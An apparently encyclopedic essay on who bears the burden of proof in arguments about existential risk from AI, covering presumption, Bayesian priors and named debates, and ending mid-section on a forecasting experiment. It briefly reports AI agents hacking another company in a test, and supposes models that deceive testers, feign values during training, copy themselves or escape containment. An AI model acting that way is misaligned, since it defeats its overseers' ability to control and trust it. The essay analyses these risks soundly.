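# The burden of argument for existential risk from AI, and what would count as meeting it

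## The claim, the basic argument and the sceptic's demand

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. The idea is older than working AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) records that Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* when he raised the prospect of machines taking control. Since then philosophers, computer scientists and, lately, AI company staff have developed the idea into an argument, which many equally well-informed people find unconvincing.

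Proponents are those who think advanced AI poses a serious risk of this kind. Sceptics hold that proponents have not made their case. This is a weaker position than that of deniers, who say the risk is negligible, because a sceptic may have no firm view of its size and simply find the proponents' reasons unconvincing. Much of the dispute between proponents and sceptics is therefore about who has to give reasons and what kind of reasons would be enough.

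### The terms

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) originally defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm must be permanent, so Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons as a global but endurable disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. "Potential" is a loose word, and Bostrom uses it to include futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. A narrower definition fits the argument about AI better: an existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future.

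Loss of control is harder to define than extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. This definition includes losses that people could reverse, which would be disastrous but not existential. An irreversible loss need not kill anybody. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for outcomes that range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, any of which could last indefinitely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people could even lose control without a machine gaining it, if AI disrupted their societies badly enough.

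Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but writers set different thresholds. A signatory of the October 2025 public statement against building it, writing in Asia Times, had in mind systems that significantly outperform every human at essentially every such task. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher threshold. Their system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. (With newer technology, the experts might win by building a superintelligence themselves.) Such a group is about the size of a large corporation, so a system meets this definition only if it outperforms the organisations to which sceptics compare it. Genewein and colleagues add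 that it would still be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Some writers, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, also want the machine's objectives to match human values. A system can meet the first standard without meeting the second. For example, one that maximises a company's revenue might do exactly what its owners intend and still harm everyone else.

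### The basic argument

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reduces the usual case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI to three premises. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, which studies the long-run effects of AI. She wrote the premises down to look for flaws in them.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe, by human lights.
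3. If most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

The main reason to expect goal-directed systems is commercial. A customer can give such a system an objective and leave the planning to it, whereas any other system needs a person to decide on the steps. Training might also produce goal-directed systems unintentionally. Finally, a system whose preferences conflict has some reason to make them consistent, which could make it more goal-directed over time. Researchers call this a coherence argument.

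On this view, the goals are likely to be bad because good ones are hard to specify and instil. Nobody has a procedure for giving a powerful AI system one particular goal. A goal that is nearly right may still be dangerous, since most goals, if a system pursues them hard enough, give it a reason to control all available resources. In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked the question. Bad goals can also look useful for a while. Grace's example is an AI system that earns a firm good money until it has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.

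Superhuman systems with bad goals might destroy humanity quickly, by inventing technologies or strategies that people could not match. Or they might gradually gain control of the future, because greater intelligence makes power and resources easier to get.

Grace doubts all of this to some extent, and her doubts about goals best show what the argument depends on. Goal-directedness comes in degrees. The extreme case is a utility maximiser, which always takes whichever action scores best on one fixed measure and so has a reason to seize anything that could affect the score. A system can be much less goal-directed than this and still be useful. Grace imagines one that tries to make Walmart profitable roughly as a manager would, with forecasts and strategic plans. It never builds nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers did not give it that pattern of behaviour.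 If maximisers are as destructive as proponents fear, buyers have a reason to prefer less goal-directed systems.

Grace also sketched a world in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about, but things have not gone that way. In July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The newsletter Big Technology describes hundreds of agents coordinating to exploit the site's security gaps in pursuit of a goal in a test. So AI systems now pursue goals in ways their makers did not plan for. This is still far from a drive to control everything, and Grace's question about how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster remains open.

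Grace replies to the claim that the goals would be bad by arguing that they could be imperfectly aligned without being catastrophic. Human beings also differ from one another in their values. Image generators that learned faces from examples hardly ever leave out the nose, and a system that learned human values from examples might come similarly close. Grace makes one large exception, for a system that understands its situation during training and feigns the values its trainers want until it is free to act on its own, because its real goals could be almost anything. In other cases, the question is whether the system's goals are too far from human ones, and nobody knows how far is too far. Time horizons also matter, since a system that cares only about winning its current chess game has no reason to amass resources for later.

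*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives a newer version of the argument, which leaves out the empty universe and refers to "competent non-aligned agents". On this version, people will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, but will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. Because developers and competition favour competence, the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals and will shape the future to suit them. This version is easier to believe than the one from 2022, but its description also fits many things that already exist.

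### The sceptic's demand

These are examples of what scientists call complex adaptive systems. Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, uses the term for systems with many parts that adapt or learn as they interact, and mentions markets, ecosystems and the immune system. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *complex adaptive system* adds corporations and societies. The market for bread is a simple case. When the wheat harvest fails, flour gets more expensive, bakers raise their prices, shoppers buy more rice and farmers sow more wheat the following year, all without anyone directing the adjustment.

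Such systems have goals only in a loose sense. Their parts change in ways that tend to improve some measure of success, such as fitness in biology or profit in economics, which Holland treats as counterparts. People can influence the whole system at what he calls lever points, where a simple intervention has a lasting effect, as a vaccine does on the immune system, but he says there is no theory of where to find them. So even before AI, people never had complete control over the systems they live among.

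The sceptic replies that existing systems fit the same description. A large corporation pursues profit, can do far more than any one person, and often does things that are bad for the people around it. States and markets fit about as well. Humanity has lived with all of them, at times miserably, but they have neither exterminated it nor permanently taken control of its future. Either the argument wrongly implies that these systems are existential risks too, or AI has some feature they lack, and the sceptic asks which. Grace and Young list this among the counterarguments to their own version. They note that the argument seems to apply to corporations, so someone needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. The proponent has to name a relevant difference, meaning a feature that existing systems lack and that would disable the checks that have kept those systems from causing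 such a catastrophe. Novelty alone is not enough, because every technology is new at some point.

Proponents usually give one of three answers. The first is that AI systems could act, and change the world, faster than people and institutions can respond. The second is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. The third is that nothing more intelligent than humans has ever existed, so humanity's survival alongside corporations and states is very weak evidence that it would survive alongside superintelligence.

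### The public argument of 2026

The question has become more pressing as AI has become more capable. Genewein and colleagues list achievements that include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. AI also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted fixes. None of this amounts to superintelligence. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, keep its pace or accelerate dramatically.

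On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, which was his own estimate and not the company's. According to *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* (Hindustan Times), Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

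President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to extinction and was more worried about losing to China, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction risk*. The journalist who writes Big Technology thought the researchers' fears were sincere but called their percentages guesswork. That seems fair, because a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), is good evidence of their worry but much weaker evidence of how much worry is warranted. The estimates also vary, with Grace and Young giving typical medians of 0.4% to 5% among AI researchers, forecasters and other relevant experts. They add that, to their knowledge, none of these groups has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

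Some critics suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. Coxon's conduct is evidence against that, since he left after four months, before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. But he also said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was predicting what the pressure to race would do. A sceptic who accepts that he and Hubinger are sincere can still ask what AI has that a corporation lacks.

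## What a burden of proof is and which burdens are in dispute

A burden of proof is an obligation to give reasons. If the side that bears it gives none, the other side's position stands. Sceptics who ask what AI has that a corporation lacks place this burden on proponents of the existential risk argument. Proponents often answer that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence should first show that it is safe. Each side can appeal to an old and respected rule, but the two rules conflict.

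### Assertion and presumption

A maxim of Roman law puts the burden of proof on the person who asserts, not the person who denies. The maxim does not settle who bears the burden on AI risk, because anyone can reword a denial as an assertion. It seems to favour sceptics, who only doubt proponents' assertion that AI could be catastrophic, but "People will keep control of superintelligence" is an assertion too. People also don't follow the maxim in ordinary conversation. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) point out in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* that somebody who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct does not normally have to produce evidence, but somebody who rejects the remark does.

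The classic account of this advantage is in *Elements of Rhetoric*, a textbook by the English clergyman Richard Whately, first published in 1828. Whately calls the advantage a presumption, and says that a position with it "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". Courts presume that a prisoner is innocent and that whoever possesses a property has a right to it. Whately thinks there is also a presumption in favour of existing institutions and prevailing opinion.

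A presumption in this sense determines who must give reasons first, not how probable a claim is. Courts presume defendants innocent without supposing that most of them are. Suppose that sceptics about existential risk from AI have the presumption, because most people expect humanity to survive new technology as it always has. Proponents must then argue first, but it does not follow that a catastrophe is unlikely. A sceptic needs a further argument to get from "you have not shown it" to "it probably won't happen".

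Whately compares the side with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who can hold out against an attack but may lose if they march into the open. An accused man who tries to prove his innocence with scraps of evidence may make himself look guilty. By the same reasoning, a sceptic does better to question the proponents' case than to volunteer weak arguments that AI is safe. But Whately also warns that people who have the presumption feel no need to look for reasons for their view until somebody attacks it, and then tend to try to answer every objection without having examined the case in its favour.

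Presumptions can also conflict. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction must overcome the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is needed. Both presumptions apply to AI. A law against training larger models would be a restriction, which puts the burden on the law's proponents, while superintelligence would be an enormous change to existing institutions, which puts the burden on the companies that want to build it.

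Whately offers little more than common sense for deciding which presumption wins. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) criticises him for never explaining what justifies a presumption, which leaves unclear how much it takes to overturn one. It also discusses Alfred Sidgwick's 1884 objection that a court has the authority to make rules about who must prove what, but nobody has that authority over argument in general. Outside such institutions, the only penalty for ignoring a burden of proof is that the audience may remain unconvinced. Sidgwick also suspected that a presumption in favour of existing beliefs might be no more than an appeal to popularity.

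People still try to claim the presumption for their side. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, told the psychologist that the "default hypothesis" should be that each generation of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, will be better than the last. Progress will level off eventually, he wrote, but nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just before AI reaches human level. Alexander also has good evidence for his view in the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-6, but that evidence is about capability. An argument that AI could cause extinction still needs premises about what goals the systems will have and what they could do.

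### Getting a hearing and winning the case

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) describes two burdens that lawyers often distinguish. The burden of production is the obligation to offer enough evidence on an issue for the jury to consider it. If a party offers too little, the judge can decide the issue without the jury. The burden of persuasion is the obligation to convince the jury by the end of the trial. It stays with the same party throughout, whereas the burden of production can pass back and forth.

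The amount of proof required depends on the decision. In the United States, probable cause is enough for a search. Most civil claims need a preponderance of the evidence, which means a more convincing case than the other side's. A few need clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Sceptics do not always make clear which of these burdens they think proponents have failed to meet. A sceptic who dismisses extinction as science fiction denies that there is anything to discuss, while someone who examines the premises and finds them doubtful, as Grace did, accepts that there is a case but finds it unpersuasive. The dismissal has become hard to defend, because the basic argument has premises that anyone can inspect, and companies are now building systems that pursue goals, as one would expect from its first premise. It is much less clear whether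 the whole argument should persuade anybody.

Outside a court there is usually no judge, but one side may still lose if the audience stays in doubt. Walton and Macagno discuss an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes it. M will invest only if convinced that the property is profitable, so if M remains in doubt, A loses even if B says nothing. Wigmore called this the risk of nonpersuasion. B is not completely safe either, because B cannot tell how strong an argument would convince M.

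A proponent who asks a legislature to limit AI development is in A's position. If the legislators remain in doubt, they pass nothing and the companies carry on. If the law already required a licence to train the largest models, the companies would be in A's position, and they could not proceed if doubt remained. The evidence about AI could be the same in both cases. Who bears the risk of nonpersuasion depends on what happens by default, and that default can be a historical accident.

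### Persuading, believing and imposing

People arguing about AI often fail to distinguish three burdens: persuading an opponent, justifying one's own belief, and justifying a policy that binds other people. Aijaz and colleagues separate two of these. Someone with an "attitudinal" burden must have enough evidence for their view, and someone with a "dialectical" burden must provide it to others. They compare the evidence to a visa, which a foreigner in the United States must always have but only sometimes has to show.

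A researcher at an AI company might spend months testing an unreleased model, repeatedly see it deceive its testers and try to copy itself to other machines, and come to believe with good reason that its successors will be dangerous. If her contract forbids her to publish the results, she can offer a sceptic only her word and some general considerations. The sceptic can reasonably remain unconvinced, even though she has good reason to stay worried. She might then confide in an old friend, a senator, who believes her because he has trusted her for twenty years. He still could not justify a ban on the strength of her word, because the people it would bind do not know her and cannot check what she saw.

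Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger put the public in a similar position in September 2026. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for hardly examining where the two men's claims came from and for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. This criticism is fair if the question is whether the public should be persuaded or governments should act on those claims, but it does not show that either man's belief is unjustified.

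Someone deciding what to believe cannot rely on the presumption. Aijaz and colleagues argue that if people want only the truth, neither proponents nor deniers of a claim start with an advantage. Evidence that makes a claim more likely makes its negation less likely by the same amount, so neither should require more evidence than the other.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that a forecast used for policy also has to be explained. Someone who predicts the odds in a horse race doesn't have to give reasons, because people are free to ignore the prediction. But a policymaker who acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of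 controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

This standard is demanding, and the other side also has trouble meeting it. Reasonable people can reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe, and they would have to live with the consequences if a company built it anyway. Bengio starts from this point in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* and argues that, without arguments that rule out the danger, rational decision-making under this much uncertainty leads to precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what governments might impose on people, while Bengio worries about what developers might impose. A person could consistently worry about both, but would then need a way to compare them.

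### How the burden grows with the claim

How much a proponent has to show also depends on the claim, and proponents make claims of very different strengths.

The weakest claim is that extinction cannot be excluded. To establish it, a proponent needs only a coherent account of how advanced AI could cause extinction, consistent with what we know. Most sceptics can accept that such an account exists, because little follows from it. Nobody can exclude an alien invasion either, but governments do not spend much time worrying about one, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe.

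A possibility of this kind can still be a good reason to investigate. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942 scientists working on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The scientists did not need to think the disaster was likely before they did the calculation. This approach is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows what the corresponding calculation would be. No equation gives the goals of a system that does not exist yet, so the investigation might never end in a clear answer.

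A claim that the chance exceeds 1% requires much more. The proponent has to say what the event is, over what period and under what conditions, and then give reasons for thinking the probability is that high. But 1% is a low threshold. Suppose that people build superhuman AI, and take the three steps in Grace's version of the argument: the systems have goals, the goals are bad, and the bad goals ruin the future. If each step has a 22% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22, or about 1.1%. So a person can think that each step is probably false and still accept the claim. At 20% for each step, the result is 0.8%, which is too low to establish the claim. Because small differences between guesses can change whether the result exceeds 1%, the proponent needs to give reasons for the guesses.

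The figures people quote seldom come with such reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* cites a 2023 survey in which experts gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century, assuming that superintelligence arrives. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These are estimates of different events over different periods, so they support one another less than they appear to. The medians that Grace and Young collected fall on both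 sides of the 1% line.

The strongest claim is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superhuman AI built with anything like present methods. Defenders of the claim have to rule out nearly every way people might survive such a system, but because the claim is conditional, they don't have to show that anyone will build one, or when.

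International Business Times gives three steps from the book's argument: nothing limits AI to human-level intelligence, the goals that developers specify in training will not remain the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and engineers cannot inspect the plans of neural networks, which they grow rather than design. For three steps to make a conclusion 95% likely in the way described above, each must be about 98% likely on average. The argument also needs a fourth step, that the system would have both the power and a reason to kill everyone. Grace suggests that AI might learn values close enough to human ones. Even a one in five chance that she is right, and that people survive as a result, would lower the probability of the title's claim to 80% at most, though it would hardly affect the 1% claim.

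Proponents and sceptics can both easily cheat, perhaps without noticing, by giving evidence for one claim and concluding another. A proponent can argue in public that everyone will die but, under questioning, defend only the claim that nobody can rule it out. A sceptic can refute the claim in the book's title and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

### The teapot and the smoke alarm

In his 1952 essay *Is There a God?*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that religious believers cannot demand that sceptics disprove a doctrine. He imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could prove him wrong, but if he said that people therefore had no right to doubt him, they would rightly think he was talking nonsense.

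Some sceptics compare superintelligence to Russell's teapot, a teapot said to orbit the sun that nobody can disprove, and hold that whoever asserts such a thing must supply the evidence. Proponents prefer to compare their warnings to a smoke alarm, which also comes without an argument. Burnt toast sets off many alarms, but it is still sensible to get up and check when one sounds at night because there may be a fire.

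One difference is that the alarm is evidence and Russell's statement about the teapot is not. The alarm is more likely to go off if there is smoke than if there is none, so hearing it should raise our estimate of the chance of a fire, even if a fire is still improbable. Russell had no way of finding out whether the teapot was there, and he would have said the same thing if it were not.

The stakes differ too. Little depends on whether the teapot exists. Getting out of bed for a fire alarm takes a few minutes, while staying in bed during a real fire could be fatal. If C is the inconvenience of getting up and L is the loss it would prevent in a real fire, getting up is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fire is greater than C divided by L. If L is 10,000 times C, getting up is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 10,000 is real.

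Aijaz and colleagues make the same point with the example of a man cleaning his brother's gutters. His own ladder is too short, and he does not know whether his brother's longer one is safe. He needs good evidence that it is safe before he climbs it, but he can decline to climb it without any evidence that it is unsafe, because he values his life more than clean gutters. They contrast him with a driver who is late for an appointment and reaches a fork in the road. A wrong turn would be equally bad either way, so the driver needs no more evidence to go left than to go right. High stakes on one side can therefore make a burden of proof unequal when people have to act, although it would be equal if they only wanted to know the truth.

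High stakes alone do not justify acting, though. Suppose someone says that the teapot will fall to Earth and kill everyone unless we pay for a rocket to remove it. We should still do nothing, because we have exactly as much reason to think that the rocket would cause the disaster. Higher stakes reduce the evidence a person needs before acting, but there must be some evidence that favors one side.

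Unlike the claim about the teapot, warnings about AI come with reasons, and some of the behaviour that proponents worried about, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, has appeared in a mild form. But a smoke alarm is so useful because people have seen many fires and false alarms and know roughly how often each occurs, and nobody has that experience with superintelligence. The expense also depends on the response the warning calls for. Paying some researchers to test AI systems is a minor expense for a whole society, much as getting out of bed is a minor inconvenience for one person. Stopping the development of advanced AI everywhere would be very expensive, so the same evidence might justify the research without justifying the ban.

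### Comparing starting assumptions instead

Some people who argue about AI risk online would rather stop talking about the burden of proof. They complain that "the burden is on you" ends a conversation, because it implies that one side has nothing to do. It can also hide an assumption about what AI is like. The burden seems to fall on whoever wants to stop AI if it is one more new technology, but on whoever wants to create it if it is more like a new species cleverer than our own. These people would rather have each side state and explain its prior probability, meaning how likely it thinks a catastrophe is before considering the evidence under discussion.

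According to Walton and Macagno, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that scholars had been too hasty in applying the legal burden of proof to everyday argument. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a rule for cases in which the evidence is inconclusive. People in a discussion often want only to become more or less confident of something, which requires no threshold. Walton and Macagno reply that everyday arguments resemble legal ones more than Hahn and Oaksford allow, because in both settings one side may have to establish a claim while the other needs only to raise doubts.

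The proposal seems right for questions of belief. Suppose someone thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, heard a bad argument that it was higher, and still thinks it is 0.1%. They should say that they started from a low figure, which lets the other side ask where it came from. "They haven't proved it" is a comment on the argument, and a bad argument for a claim usually isn't evidence against the claim unless we would expect good arguments to be available if it were true.

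The proposal works less well for policy. A legislature cannot wait until everyone's probabilities agree, and if it does nothing, the companies continue as before. Some rule has to determine what happens while people are in doubt, and the rule will favour somebody. Comparing probabilities will not settle which rule to use, so it is better to argue about that openly.

Starting assumptions also need justification. If a proponent starts by putting the risk at 20% and a sceptic at 0.1%, they know where they disagree, but neither has given the other a reason to change their estimate. A sceptic who cites corporations and states offers such a reason by proposing past cases from which to estimate the odds. A proponent who thinks these are the wrong cases has to explain why or suggest better ones.

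## Extraordinary claims and prior probabilities

Sceptics who start from a low estimate of the risk often defend it with the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made the phrase famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, while discussing alien visitors. The idea goes back at least to 1748, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false.

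The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a numerical example of this in 1814. He imagined an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and a witness who tells the truth nine times out of ten. The witness announces that a ball drawn from the urn is white. In 10,000 draws, the white ball would come out about 10 times, and the witness would correctly report it 9 times. A black ball would come out 9,990 times, and the witness would wrongly call it white 999 times. Only 9 of the 1,008 "white" announcements would be true, so we should disbelieve this one even though the witness is usually right.

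Laplace also gave an example in which a low probability does not matter. This time the urn holds 1,000 numbered tickets, and the same witness says that number 79 came out. The chance of that was also 1 in 1,000, but we should be 90% confident that it happened. A witness who was lying or mistaken could have named any other number and had no special reason to say 79. So we also have to ask how likely we would be to hear the claim if it were false.

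The philosopher David Thorstad used the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence as the title of a post in his series *Epistemics*. The post opens with a writer's remarks on more than 100,000 UFO sightings since 1940. About 5% of them are hard to explain, and the writer reluctantly gives substantial weight to the possibility that some were amazing devices belonging to secret groups, on Earth or beyond it. But among 100,000 reports we would expect many puzzling ones even if there were nothing strange in the sky, so the 5,000 are weaker evidence than they sound.

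### The slogan as arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the slogan precise. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1 in 10 is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the claim is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20, someone with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 should raise their odds from 1:9,999 to 20:9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. With a prior of 1 in 10, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 20:9, or about 69%.

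| Prior probability | After evidence with a ratio of 20 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 999 |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 99 |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 9 |

Both people saw the same evidence, agreed on how strong it was and revised their estimates correctly, but the gap between them grew from about 10 percentage points to about 69. So two people can still disagree after a long exchange of evidence without either of them being stubborn.

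The rule also works in the other direction. Someone who starts with a 10% estimate of the risk would need evidence 111 times more likely if AI is safe than if it isn't to lower it to 0.1%, so to them the sceptic's claim is extraordinary.

People also disagree about likelihood ratios. A proponent may think that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much more likely to happen if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it is not. A sceptic may reply that we should expect such incidents from any new and faulty technology, which puts the ratio close to 1. Several weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. Three with a ratio of 20 each would raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to 44%, but only if they are independent. Ten researchers who are all worried because they read the same argument do not count as ten pieces of evidence.

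### Andreessen and Chilson

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the slogan against the existential risk argument on Lex Fridman's podcast. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, had language models break down what the podcast's guests said about AI into premises and conclusions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. Shortened a little, Andreessen's premises are:

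1. Arguments that AI will destroy humanity offer no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and nothing could falsify them.
2. Claims of that kind are religious speculation and not science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
4. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
5. The arguments contradict themselves, since they describe a system that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule derails it.

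Andreessen concludes that the arguments are unfounded speculation. The models marked the fourth premise as implicit, meaning they added it because the conclusion does not follow without it. It is the premise that proponents are most likely to reject.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, calls the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* an extraordinary claim in his review for Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares support it with thought experiments instead of evidence. He also accuses them of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. They define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, so any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. Chilson objects that an economist can understand markets without directing them.

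Andreessen's complaint about testing is only partly right. On the same podcast, Yudkowsky said that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get past security measures. Researchers can test for each of those abilities. They cannot safely test whether an escaped system would kill everyone or whether people would survive. The prediction in Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* also seems hard to test by experiment. An untestable claim may still be true, and people sometimes have to decide whether to act on one.

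The charge of contradiction fails because being able to do something is different from wanting to do it. A good tax lawyer understands what the legislature meant and uses the loophole anyway. Likewise, a system could know exactly what its makers intended and still pursue the goal training happened to give it. Andreessen's premise would hold if great intelligence guaranteed good goals, but he would have to argue for that.

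*Extraordinary claims*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, suggests that a claim is extraordinary if it includes precise details that nothing yet supports, or if it breaks a deep regularity in how the world works. By this test, a claim is not extraordinary merely because its consequences sound extreme, because it would call for expensive policies or because few people believe it. Yudkowsky, who wrote much of Arbital, has an interest in whether the claim of existential risk from AI counts as extraordinary, but the test seems broadly right. It counts against some uses of the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", since human extinction sounds extreme but would break no law of nature, and many other species have died out.

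Proponents do not entirely pass this test, though. If they describe a particular kind of system acquiring a particular goal, hiding it, escaping and killing everyone, they need to support each of those details. The broader claim that people might somehow lose control of superintelligence has far fewer details to support. Sceptics can also argue that extinction would break a regularity, since humanity has survived everything so far. Whether we can infer much about AI from that record depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which we estimate the odds.

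Truong and colleagues suggest that Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about how extraordinary the claim is because they disagree about whether the story of an AI escaping makes sense. That can't be the whole explanation, because a person could accept that every step in the story is possible and still think the whole sequence very unlikely, as most of us do with the plots of good thrillers.

This is why Chilson has a point about thought experiments, which can show that a story is coherent but can do little to show that it is probable. His point about the definition of intelligence is also fair, but it weakens the argument less than he thinks, because Katja Grace's version does not define intelligence as steering, and its main reason for expecting systems with goals is commercial.

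Chilson's own evidence is outdated. He says that language models cannot act in the world, and that engineers use traditional, interpretable methods to design the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans. In current agents, the trained model does most of the planning, and nobody fully understands how.

The demand for extraordinary proof is reasonable if the question is whether to believe that everyone will die, but less so if the question is whether to look into the danger. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that because so much is at stake, people who want to set the risk aside have much more to prove than people who want others to take it seriously.

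### Eight weeks of argument

If priors matter this much, even careful people should find it hard to persuade one another about AI, and a 2023 experiment suggests that they do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, March 2024) describes the experiment, which had 22 participants. Eleven were worried about AI, all of them specialists recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were sceptics, of whom two were specialists and nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

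The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people live comfortably under machines they cannot control. The table gives each group's median answers.

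| Question | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

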